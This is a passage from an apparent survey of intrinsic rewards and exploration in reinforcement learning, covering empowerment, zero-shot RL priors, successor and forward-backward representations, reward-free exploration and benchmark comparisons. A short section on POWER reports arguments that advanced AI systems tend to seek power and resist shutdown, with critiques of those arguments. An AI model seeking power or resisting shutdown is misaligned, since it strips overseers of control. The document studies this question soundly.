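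The even start is safest, but it isn't always best on average. If the reward is in the favoured place 70% of the time and equally likely to be in each of the others, the uneven start needs only about 1.4 bits on average. The theorem covers the worst case and so needs no prior over tasks, but a designer who knows which tasks are likely can do better. The opponent can also reward any state, so if a state includes the direction the agent faces or the channel on a television, the agent has to prepare for tasks about those details too.

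The strongest assumption is that the agent can move to its new state distribution in one exact step. A real agent can only adjust its policy. It has to discover where the reward is, and learn by trial and error how each adjustment changes the states it visits. The KL term doesn't measure how hard this is. Suppose the starting policy spends 1% of its time beyond the locked door. Raising that to nearly 100% gives a KL term of roughly log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, however many attempts the agent needs to learn how.

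Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this form of adaptation is somewhat unrealistic. They also treat each skill as having its own parameters, whereas in practice one network usually has to represent all the skills. The guarantee covers new rewards in the environment where the agent learned its skills, so it does not extend to a room with a different layout.

### Tasks that use up options

Some tasks require the agent to give up options. If reaching the goal in the key-and-door room ends the episode, nothing the agent does afterwards has any effect, so empowerment at the goal is 0. An agent trained only on empowerment may learn to stay near the goal, where stepping onto it is an option, but its reward gives it no incentive to take that step.

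Klyubin and colleagues discuss a similar counterexample, in which the task is to let the pole fall to the right. They reply that an upright pole is still a good starting state, since the agent can easily let it fall later but can't raise a fallen one. This is a good argument for maximising empowerment until the task is known, but not for maximising it permanently, because the agent would keep preserving its options without ever using them.

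They also suggest that a longer horizon can justify a temporary loss of options. A predator has fewer options while it spends time and energy on a chase, but a successful hunt lets it live longer and do more. But a long horizon can also make all states look equally good, as in the room with the key, and it doesn't help if completing the task closes off options permanently.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combine the measure with a task reward:

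maximise I(A; S′), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄

Q(s, A) is the expected task return after the action sequence A, and Q̄ is the lowest average return the designer will accept. Suppose the agent is in an open area of the grid, looks one step ahead and must take a shortest route. If the goal is diagonal to the agent, two moves are equally good, and empowerment falls from the original 2.3 bits to 1 bit. If the goal is straight ahead, only one move is acceptable and empowerment is 0. Lowering Q̄ gives the agent more options but allows it to take a worse route.

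Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that giving up some return can be worthwhile when goals change often and unexpectedly. How much to give up therefore depends on how likely the goal is to change, which is again an assumption about future tasks. Salge and colleagues describe shared environments in which one agent can raise its empowerment only by lowering another's, so a designer may prefer to reward an assistant for the empowerment of the people it helps rather than its own.

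## Assuming a distribution of possible tasks

How many options an agent should keep open depends on which tasks it might get. A designer can write down a prior over tasks and train the agent to do well on average under that prior.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning takes this approach. The agent first learns about an environment without any task reward, often from recordings of other agents. It later receives a reward function, usually as a sample of states with their rewards, and has to act well immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) rules out further training, planning and heavy computation at that point, so the agent can only select a policy it has already learned.

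Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, writes the objective as

maximise E over r drawn from β of [ V_r(π_z) ], where z = Φ(r)

Here β is the prior over tasks and r is one reward function drawn from it. The function Φ turns r into a code z, a short list of numbers. The agent then follows the policy π_z, and V_r(π_z) is the return it earns on r. Training adjusts both Φ and the policies.

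With unlimited memory, the code could be the whole reward function, and the agent could store the best policy for each one. But even a room of 24 squares, each worth either 0 or 1, has 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million possible reward functions. In practice, many of them have to share a code, and the prior determines which ones can share with the least loss of performance.

### Four priors

Ollivier shows how to train for four priors that assume as little as possible about the task.

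| Prior | How to draw a reward function | A likely task in the room |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Give every state an independent random reward | Each square has its own reward or penalty, unrelated to its neighbours' |
| Smooth | Make rewards similar in states that follow one another | One side of the door is good and the other is bad |
| Single goal | Pick one state at random and reward only that state | Reach one particular square |
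| Scattered goals | Pick several states and give each a random positive or negative weight | Reach one of two good squares and stay off a bad one |

The first two priors are Gaussian. The probability density of a reward function r is proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/2), where

white noise: ‖r‖² = E[ r(s)² ]

smooth: ‖r‖² = E[ (r(s) − r(s′))² ] + α E[ r(s)² ]

The averages run over the training data, s′ is the state that followed s, and α is a small positive number.

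Suppose one reward function is 1 on every far square and −1 on every near square, while another alternates between 1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern. A white-noise prior makes them equally likely, since r(s)² is always 1 for both. Suppose also that every step in the data moves the agent to a neighbouring square, and that 1% of the steps go through the door. With α = 0.1, ‖r‖² is 0.01 × 4 + 0.1 = 0.14 for the first function and 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 for the second, so the smooth prior makes the first about seven times as likely. This prior penalises reward differences between squares the agent moves between, rather than squares that are close on the map, so squares on opposite sides of the wall can have very different rewards.

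The scattered prior is the same as the single-goal prior when there is only one goal, and it approaches the white-noise prior as the number of goals grows, if the weights are scaled suitably.

All four priors depend on how often each state occurs in the data. Under white noise, a square that makes up 4% of the data gets rewards with a standard deviation of 5, while one that makes up 1% gets a standard deviation of 10. The single-goal prior picks goals in proportion to their frequency, so if the recorded agents seldom opened the door, few training goals are behind it. Ollivier gives rare goals larger rewards to compensate.

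None of these priors favours any behaviour in advance. Under the Gaussian priors, the average reward is 0 in every state, because each reward function is as likely as its negative. Under the single-goal prior with Ollivier's scaling, the average is 1 in every state. So in an endless task, an agent that had to commit to one policy before seeing the reward would do equally well on average with any policy. A novelty bonus makes the agent go through the door before it has a task, whereas these priors only make it prepare for tasks on both sides of it.

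A designer who can't choose between priors can alternate between them during training, because the objective for a mixture is the weighted average of the separate objectives. Di Ventura and colleagues describe a method, Functional Reward Encoding, that trains on a mixture of goals, linear functions and the outputs of random neural networks. Ollivier points out that nobody knows how sensitive the method's performance is to the choice of random networks.

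### Successor features

The agent needs a way to get from a reward function to a policy without learning again. One method describes each state by a few features φ(s) and approximates the reward as a weighted sum of them:

r(s) ≈ z₁φ₁(s) + z₂φ₂(s) + …

The weights are the code z. For each policy, the agent learns its successor features ψ, the discounted totals of each feature it can expect in future. The policy's return on any such reward is then

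z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + …

Suppose the first feature is 1 when the agent is carrying the key, the second is 1 when it is on the far side of the door, and each is 0 otherwise. One policy picks up the key on the fifth step and stays on the near side. Another also picks up the key on the fifth step, but goes through the door on the tenth and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the totals and the returns on two tasks are as follows.

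| | Stay on the near side | Go through the door |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total for carrying the key | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Total for being on the far side | 0 | 3.9 |
| Return if only the far side pays 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Return if the key pays 1 and the far side −2 | 6.6 | −1.2 |

The totals stay the same when the task changes, so comparing the policies takes only a few multiplications. In practice, the agent learns a whole family of policies, each trained on the reward that its code describes. Once the real reward is available, linear regression on the sample of states and rewards gives the code. If the features can express the reward exactly and training worked perfectly, the policy for that code is the best one for the task.

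The features can't fit most rewards exactly, so the method acts as if the fitted reward were the real one. Ollivier proved that this is optimal on average under the white-noise prior. Under that prior, the part of the reward that the features miss is noise, equally likely to be good or bad in any state, so the agent can ignore it. Designers who use successor features this way implicitly assume that prior.

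A corridor of five squares, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, shows what happens when the white-noise assumption is wrong. The only feature is the position. If the goal is at position 1 and has a reward of 1, regression over the five squares gives a weight of 0.1. The fitted reward is 0.1 times the position, which is highest at position 2, so the agent walks past the goal to the end of the corridor. If rewards are white noise, that is the right decision given a weight of 0.1. But if every task has a single goal with a reward of 1, a weight of 0.1 is only possible when the goal is at position 1, so the agent should stop there.

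Ollivier also found an implicit prior in VISR, a method that combines successor features with skill discovery. VISR chooses features to maximise the mutual information between codes and visited states. Apart from how VISR scales features and codes, this also maximises average performance over white-noise rewards. The result complements Eysenbach and colleagues' minimax theorem, which covers skills under the worst possible reward.

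### Forward-backward representations

With successor features, someone has to choose the features or a separate way of learning them. Forward-backward representations learn them together with the policies. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward gives the return:

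Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

A full table of M would be enormous, so the method approximates it with two shorter lists of numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the data. The forward list F summarises where the agent will go from here under the policy for code z. The backward list B summarises what it means to arrive at s′. Putting the approximation into the previous formula gives

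Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = E[ B(s′) r(s′) ]

The agent therefore computes the code by averaging B over the sampled states, weighting each state by its reward. It sets z to this code and takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates a 2021 theorem by Touati and Ollivier that this procedure gives the best policy for any bounded reward if the approximation is exact for every code.

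The method has no explicit prior over tasks. It is trained to predict where many policies lead, which Ollivier compares to learning a model of the world. This suits a designer who doesn't know what tasks to expect, but one who knows the distribution of tasks would probably do better by training for it directly.

### Tasks that share a code

When several reward functions have the same code, the agent has to use one policy for all of them. Ollivier proved that the best policy is the one that is optimal for their average reward. This is because a fixed policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent visits each state, so its average return over the possible rewards equals its return on the average reward.

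An open corridor has a possible goal five steps to the left and another five steps to the right. Both goals have the same code. The goal is on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the correct goal. The average reward per step is therefore 0.6 at the left position and 0.4 at the right. With γ = 0.9, staying at the correct goal from the fifth step gives a discounted return of 0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.56.

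| Behaviour | Average return |
|---|---:|
| Always go left | 3.94 |
| Toss a fair coin at the start | 3.28 |
| Always go right | 2.62 |

The agent always goes left. If the goal is on the right, it stays on the wrong square forever and gets no reward. Choosing a direction by coin toss would give an expected return of 3.28 wherever the goal is, but the objective is only the average return over tasks, so a policy gets no extra credit for avoiding the bad case.

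A person would go left, notice that no reward arrived and walk ten steps back to the right. That plan is worth about 4.85, but it needs a policy that responds to the rewards it receives. A zero-shot policy depends only on the current state and the code, because the method assumes that the code contains everything the agent needs to know about the task. When the reward is uncertain, Ollivier recommends meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt. One could also penalise variation in returns across tasks, which under white noise amounts to making each policy spread its time over more states.

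A short code can also lead to policies that consider very few states. Suppose the agent can reach any state quickly and stay there, and the code is a single number. Under any Gaussian prior, the best feature is positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else. The agent compares the rewards at those two states and goes to the better one. In the room, it would ignore the other 22 squares. If rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1, it would earn 0.56 per step on average, compared with about 1.95 for an agent that could compare all 24.

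The smooth prior gives nearby states similar rewards, which moves the two states further apart but doesn't remove this problem. Under a single-goal prior, the features can't be zero almost everywhere, because they must register a goal wherever it appears. Ollivier therefore suggests mixing dense and sparse priors, but leaves open how much this would help.

### Learning the prior from behaviour

Successor-feature and forward-backward methods usually train on codes drawn evenly from all directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally large, this matches the white-noise prior except for the overall size of the reward, which doesn't affect the best policy. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) found in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that such codes make poor training tasks. The agent's body and surroundings limit which combinations of features it can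 produce, so on most random codes all policies earn nearly the same return.

For codes with d numbers, they proved that the variance in return between policies is, on average,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where each λ measures how much achievable behaviour varies along one direction. If behaviour varies in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.1 for codes of 50 numbers and 0.005 for codes of 1,000. The agent then has little to learn from, and errors in training can easily hide the difference between a good policy and a bad one.

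Bendib and colleagues derived the training tasks from recorded behaviour instead. They cut it into stretches of random length and summed the discounted features along each one. They scaled each sum to length 1, which gives the code that rewards that stretch most highly. They then fitted a probability distribution to these codes and drew training tasks from it.

They tested this on three simulated robots, with tasks such as walking, running, jumping and flipping. Across several ways of learning features, the new task distribution raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average over uniform sampling. It did better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two. With codes of 750 or 1,000 numbers, the usual methods nearly failed on two of the robots, while the new distribution still worked. Mixing uniform tasks back in generally lowered performance.

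A perfect learner would find the best policy for every code under either distribution. The improvement shows that a real learner benefits from training on the right tasks, much as Sorg and colleagues' limited planners benefited from the right reward. It doesn't show that behaviour data is always a good source of tasks. The recordings came from agents trained with a novelty bonus, random network distillation, so the learned distribution reflects the assumption that novel states are worth visiting. The test tasks were also ordinary movements that such data is likely to contain. In the key-and-door room, if hardly any recorded agents had opened the door, few training tasks would reward being on the far side.

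Changing the features can help too. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) adds a penalty that concentrates information about rewards in fewer dimensions, and reports consistent gains on movement, navigation and manipulation tasks.

### Can one representation serve every reward?

The theorem about forward-backward representations guarantees the best policy for every reward only if the approximation is exact. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proved that an exact approximation requires codes with at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions. Even ignoring the key and the door, the room has 24 squares, four directions the agent can face and seven actions, which makes 672 pairs. In a continuous environment, the number is infinite. With a shorter code, the estimated returns are always arbitrarily far off for some rewards.

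*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that a reward function contains more information than a fixed list of numbers can hold, so some of it is lost. Zheng and colleagues show that bad rewards exist for every short code, but not that a user is likely to choose one. The designer again needs a prior to know how likely that is.

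*The Laplacian Keyboard* identifies rewards that short codes handle well. Its features are the k smoothest patterns over the environment's states, and the error they cause in the optimal value is at most

‖r‖_G / ( (1 − γ) √λ )

‖r‖_G measures how much the reward changes between neighbouring states, and λ gets larger as the designer adds features. The smooth prior penalises these changes, so it favours rewards with a small ‖r‖_G. A single-goal reward is much harder to fit because it jumps from 0 to 1 in one step. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error in the fitted reward by up to 100.

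In a four-room grid, a policy based on five of these features never reached the goal. *The Laplacian Keyboard* adds a second policy that learns from the task reward and changes the code every few steps. This second policy found a nearly optimal route by combining three behaviours of six steps each. The method is no longer strictly zero-shot, because the second policy needs a short period of learning.

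Zheng and colleagues also examined whether training reaches the right representation. In the forward-backward method, F predicts where the policy will go and the policy uses F to choose its actions, so changing one changes the other. The usual proof that such updates converge doesn't apply, and whether they converge in general is an open question. In an environment with only three states, the method hadn't reached the exact solution after 100,000 training steps.

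The proposed alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts only the behaviour of the agent that collected the data, then improves on that behaviour once. It converged within 40,000 steps in the small environment. Across ten larger domains, it raised zero-shot performance by 24% on average. One improvement step may not be enough when the best behaviour differs greatly from the behaviour in the data.

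In the same experiments, different methods seemed to suit different tasks. HILP builds a space in which distances match the number of steps between states, and trains on rewards for moving in a given direction through it. It scored 30 on tasks where a robot had to move a cube to a goal, compared with 3 for the one-step method. On tasks where a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run or jump, it scored 352, compared with 645 for the one-step method. The methods differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if an assumption about goals helps mainly on goal-reaching tasks.

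Some aims don't correspond to any single reward function. Spreading time evenly over the room, for example, may require random behaviour. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations* shows that the standard method can miss a uniformly random policy even when that policy is optimal, and extends the method to cover more varied policies.

### Exploring for any possible reward

According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the quality of forward-backward representations depends on both the length of the code and how well the data covers the environment. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jeen removed every leftward move from a dataset recorded in a maze. A forward-backward agent overestimated the value of the moves it had never seen and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowered its estimates for unseen moves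 reached both.

Research on reward-free exploration studies how much experience an agent has to collect before it can handle any reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of the problem in which the agent explores for a number of episodes and then stops. The agent then receives a reward function, possibly the hardest one for it, and has to use only the data it collected to compute a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible.

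Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent temporarily receives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that reach it.
2. It collects data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random.
3. It estimates from the data how likely each action is to lead to each state.
4. When the real reward arrives, it uses these estimates to plan.

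The agent can neglect states it could hardly ever reach. If even the best policy gets through a door only once in a million episodes, the rewards behind that door make almost no difference to the average return.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. When the environment's rules can differ from one time step to the next, the number of episodes the agent needs grows as follows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

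| What the agent knows while exploring | Episodes needed |
|---|---:|
| The reward | S A H³ / ε² |
| A limited list of possible rewards | S A H³ / ε² |
| Nothing about the reward | S² A H³ / ε² |

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on the rate in the last row, except by constant and logarithmic factors. It also achieves the rate in the middle row at looser accuracy targets than earlier work required.

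Preparing for every reward therefore takes an extra factor of S in experience. Doubling the number of states doubles the experience needed for one known reward but quadruples the amount needed for all rewards. The agent needs more because it has to learn accurate probabilities for every possible next state, whereas for one reward it only has to know how good the next state will be on average. A list of possible tasks removes the need for most of that extra experience, even if the designer can't say which tasks are more likely.

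These results also clarify when to reward an agent for covering all states evenly. Jin and colleagues note that a policy with exactly the maximum state entropy would give good coverage, but that the known method of learning one needs an amount of experience that grows with S⁵. Ridel and Cohen base their analysis on the sum of the logarithms of all visit frequencies, which falls without limit as visits to any state approach zero, whereas entropy falls only slightly if the agent neglects one rare state. The guarantees apply to environments with a manageable number of distinct states, so they don't directly cover neural networks that take camera images as input.

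### POWER

A prior over rewards can also measure how useful it is to be in a particular state. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), define a state's POWER as the optimal value an agent can expect from there, averaged over a distribution of rewards:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E over r drawn from β of [ V*_r(s) − r(s) ]

V*_r(s) is the return from s under the best policy for r. Subtracting r(s) removes the current state's reward, and the first factor converts the total into an average per step. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* relates this quantity to the everyday idea of power as the ability to achieve goals in general.

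Computing POWER means finding the best policy for each reward and only then averaging the results. A single policy chosen in advance would get less reward on average, because the agent couldn't adapt it to the reward. POWER therefore measures how valuable a state is to an agent that will learn its task before it acts.

Suppose γ is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters, and the agent can stay on any square it can reach. The table compares the agent's POWER under two priors with its empowerment over a horizon long enough to reach any of those squares.

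| Squares within reach | Empowerment | POWER, independent rewards between 0 and 1 | POWER, one random goal worth 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (trapped) | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 12 (door locked for good) | 3.6 bits | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 24 (both sides) | 4.6 bits | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Losing the key for good always lowers empowerment by one bit. With independent rewards, it lowers POWER by only 0.04, because the best of the 12 near squares is probably almost as good as the best of all 24. With a single random goal, it lowers POWER by half, because the goal is behind the door half the time. A designer who wants to know how much an option is worth therefore has to choose a distribution of tasks. Penalties for making possible future tasks harder also average over such a distribution.

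Turner and colleagues later proved that, in a certain sense, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Shutting an agent down removes its options, so other researchers have used such results to argue that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards.

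*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that even if power helps with most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it whatever the consequences. Money helps with many goals, for example, but a person who also cares about fairness and other people's welfare won't rob a bank to get it. POWER averages over possible rewards, while an agent's behaviour depends on the reward it actually has. If that reward includes a large enough penalty for taking options away from others, the best policy may avoid doing so.

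## How the same proxy performs in different environments

A proxy that suits one environment may be useless in another. Researchers find out how often that happens by running several proxies in several environments with the same learning algorithm. If the algorithm changed too, they couldn't tell whether the proxy or the algorithm caused a difference in score.

### Bonuses across Atari games

For several years, researchers judged exploration bonuses mainly by their results on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested two pseudo-count bonuses, a prediction-error bonus and random network distillation with the same learner, Rainbow. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual, and then ran it on other games with the same settings. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration,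 in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally takes a random one.

On Montezuma's Revenge, most of the bonuses easily beat the ε-greedy baseline. On the other games that researchers considered hard to explore, there was no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy did clearly better. On a set of five mostly easy games, one pseudo-count bonus did worse than ε-greedy on four. Prediction error and distillation matched ε-greedy but never beat it. An agent in an easy game finds points by chance anyway, so a bonus adds little and can draw the agent away from scoring.

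Tuning might explain this, since a bonus tuned on a game with very rare rewards could be too large elsewhere. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually set the bonus's weight β by hand, and that the right value may differ between tasks and between stages of training. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation by retuning two of the bonuses on five other games. On Seaquest, one of the five, the pseudo-count bonus's advantage over ε-greedy rose from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus did better on easy games outside the tuning set. Training for 1 billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help on the hard games either.

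The learner mattered more. Researchers had classified the hard games as hard because an older algorithm, DQN, failed on them with ε-greedy exploration, whereas Rainbow often did as well with ε-greedy as with a bonus. The bonuses also scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge with Rainbow than in the papers that introduced them, so some of the apparent progress in bonuses probably came from better learners. (The comparison tested the bonus formulas alone. Burda and colleagues' distillation agent had used other techniques that were important to its score.)

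Across all 60 games, only NoisyNets clearly improved on ε-greedy. It adds adjustable noise to the agent's network and uses no bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, it did worse than most of the bonus methods.

### Coverage as a stand-in for usefulness

When there is no task to score, researchers often measure how much of the environment an agent has seen. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) examined how such measures relate to task reward in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and a Minecraft wood-chopping task, giving 26 combinations of agent and environment. Some agents sought task reward, some sought novelty, one acted at random and one did nothing.

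They then calculated three intrinsic measures from the recordings. They shrank each image to 8×8 pixels with four levels of brightness so that they could count repeats. They also scored each agent's similarity to human players by dividing the number of distinct images both had seen by the number either had seen.

| Intrinsic measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
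|---|---:|---:|
| Variety of images seen (input entropy) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward correlated with human similarity at only 0.67. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be better for designing agents that behave like people. However, their similarity score compares only what the players saw, not what they did. Input entropy also depends only on the images, which may explain part of its 0.89 correlation.

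The three measures' correlations with task reward also varied between games. In Montezuma's Revenge, none was above 0.19, although seven agents are too few for a reliable figure. The agent trained on the distillation bonus alone saw more varied images than the one that also received task reward (an entropy of 8.4 against 7.5), but it earned only about a twentieth as much task reward. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy, because just turning the camera produces many different images.

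These correlations describe existing agents and may not hold once an agent optimises one of the measures. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, define good exploration by how well an agent's experience can substitute for the experience it would have had under other policies. They construct a simple environment in which agents can maximise count, prediction-error, empowerment or information-gain rewards and still explore worse than they could have. This example proves that maximising these rewards can fail even when the designer wants only information, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

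### Exploring before the task arrives

In the Atari comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues, agents received task reward throughout training. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested the other use of a proxy, in which the agent trains for 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward alone and then has 100,000 steps to learn a task. Their benchmark has four tasks for each of three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm). They tested eight intrinsic rewards with the same learner. A score of 100% means matching an agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

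The best methods reached 40–70%. When the agents received exact positions and joint angles, starting from a random network was about as good as most kinds of pre-training. Pre-training was more useful when they received camera images, but most methods scored 20–50% lower than with exact readings. Two entropy rewards scored highest with exact readings and a prediction-error reward scored highest with images, while rewards for learning skills scored lower. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pre-training brought no improvement or made the result worse.

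*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same benchmark with a different learner. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and practises on the predicted results. The table shows scores for learning from images, with and without pre-training on a disagreement reward.

| Pre-training | Original learner | Learner with a world model |
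|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18% | 28% |
| Disagreement | 39% | 77% |

Pre-training raised one learner's score by 21 percentage points and the other's by 49. With a world model, longer pre-training helped every family of reward. A different intrinsic reward, better fine-tuning and extra planning raised the score to 94%.

Rajeswar and colleagues attribute the difference to what each agent can reuse. An agent without a world model mainly carries over a policy and value estimates for the intrinsic reward, which may have little to do with the task. An agent with a world model carries over knowledge of how its body moves, which every task needs. In their tests, reusing the old value estimates always hurt performance. Reusing the old policy helped the two walking robots but hurt the arm, which had to find one particular spot.

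They also point out that the environment is almost identical in the two phases, which makes the benchmark easier for a world model. The 94% score is therefore evidence of transfer between tasks, not between environments. In a separate test, they added delays, randomness and changes to the robot's body after pre-training. The pre-trained agents still did better than agents that trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps.

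### Twenty-four rewards and three kinds of world model

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this approach to 24 intrinsic rewards, which they divided into nine for curiosity, four for entropy and eleven for empowerment or skills. They combined these with three ways of learning the world model. One reconstructs each observation from the model's internal state, another predicts a compressed description of the next observation, and the third matches the internal state to a compressed description of the current observation.

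Each intrinsic reward could affect the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. The researchers then trained a separate policy for the task entirely inside the model, using a task-reward predictor trained on the same experience. They call the result zero-shot because the agent collects no experience aimed at the task, although it still has to train a new policy.

The same proxy was tested in two very different settings. One was a suite of 25 control tasks, such as balancing and walking. The other was Craftax Classic, a version of the survival game Crafter, in which many achievements depend on earlier ones.

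| | Control tasks | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Readings from the body | Images |
| Exploration | 1 million steps | 5 million steps |
| Best score, relative to training on the task | About 100%, for many rewards | 51% |
| Leading rewards | Disagreement, an information-gain estimate (CIG) and Never Give Up | Simple prediction error |
| Entropy and skill rewards | Many beat random exploration | Many of the same rewards gave no benefit |

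When Keller and colleagues gave a simulated walker only camera images, the best rewards still led to policies about as good as those trained on the task, so images can't be the whole reason for the gap. They suggest that a world model can exploit the regular physics of a walking body, whereas Craftax requires the agent to remember and plan long chains of steps. But Craftax also has different actions and rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

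The ranking changed again when the agents could practise the task. In Craftax, the best reward was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, its agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

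Those figures exclude the 5 million steps of exploration. For a single task, pre-training and practice together take 5.5 million steps, more than the 3.1 million. If each task brought the same saving, pre-training would reduce the total number of steps for two or more tasks.

More elaborate rewards weren't reliably better. Across nine combinations of setting and world model, simple prediction error improved the score after practice by an average of 17.7% of the fully trained score, disagreement by 19.8%, and CIG by only 10.7%, although CIG had been among the best on the control tasks.

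Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall. Their summary compares the best four rewards from each family, which favours curiosity because they tested nine curiosity rewards and only four entropy rewards. They also chose the best four using the same results that they summarise. One entropy reward, Proto-RL, had an average gain of 25.8%, higher than any of the curiosity rewards mentioned here.

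Results could differ sharply between tasks even within one environment. In a simulated kitchen, an agent with a distillation reward learned enough to open the microwave every time. None of the 24 rewards enabled an agent to open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to any success with the bottom burner, with a success rate of 20%.

### Why entropy and skill rewards lost their benefit

Most of the entropy rewards measure how far a new state is from remembered ones, so they depend on the features used to measure distance. In Craftax, an agent could presumably earn such a reward by crossing new terrain without making a tool. Proto-RL and a variant of APT, another entropy reward, differ mainly in how they learn and sample these features, yet Proto-RL's average gain was 25.8% and the APT variant's was −1.7%. This suggests the choice of features matters a great deal. It doesn't fully explain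 the failures in Craftax, though, because entropy rewards still performed well when the walker had only images.

Skill and empowerment rewards also did much worse with image observations in the walker experiments. Keller and colleagues suspect that the networks that estimate mutual information work poorly on such complex observations. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly, for example by giving the same agents a better estimator.

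The design also put skill rewards at a disadvantage. An agent that learns skills can normally reuse them, but here the task policy couldn't, so the skills could help only by producing useful experience for the world model. Several of the empowerment rewards were also one-step approximations.

Ji and colleagues' agents, which were rewarded for empowerment, did well in Crafter, but their reward measured control over the inventory rather than the whole image, and they trained for a billion steps. The poor results in Craftax therefore count against the versions tested there more than against rewarding control in general.

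### Carrying exploration to new environments

In most of these experiments, the agent explored the same environment in which it later had to do the task. Parisi, Dean and colleagues, in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, instead trained agents to explore three grid environments with keys, doors and other objects, then moved them to ten environments, seven of them new. Their own reward, C-BET, is

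reward = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) is the number of visits to the new state and N(c) is the number of times the agent has seen the same change in its surroundings.

Suppose an agent in the key-and-door room has been in a corner 4 times and picked up the key 9 times. The kind of change it sees when it steps into the corner has occurred 500 times. A count bonus of 1/√N is 0.5 for the corner and 0.33 for the key, so the agent prefers the corner. C-BET gives 1/504 ≈ 0.002 for the corner and 1/18 ≈ 0.056 for the key. C-BET's reward is based on the assumption that rare changes, such as picking up a key or opening a door, are worth causing.

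Agents first trained an exploration policy on the intrinsic reward alone. That policy then stayed fixed and influenced a new policy, which learned from the task reward. C-BET transferred best, and agents trained with it solved a harder maze than agents trained with any other reward. The count bonus worked mainly in familiar environments. In one six-room environment, agents with a count bonus succeeded when they started from scratch but failed when they used an exploration policy trained in another environment.

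Transfer with prediction error, distillation and a related reward called RIDE was harmful in all but the easiest environments. Parisi and colleagues explain that the rules of these grids are simple, so the prediction networks learned them quickly and the reward faded before the policy had learned to explore. They reset C-BET's counts at random moments to keep its reward from fading in the same way. C-BET's advantage may therefore come partly from its reward lasting longer, not only from rewarding rare changes.

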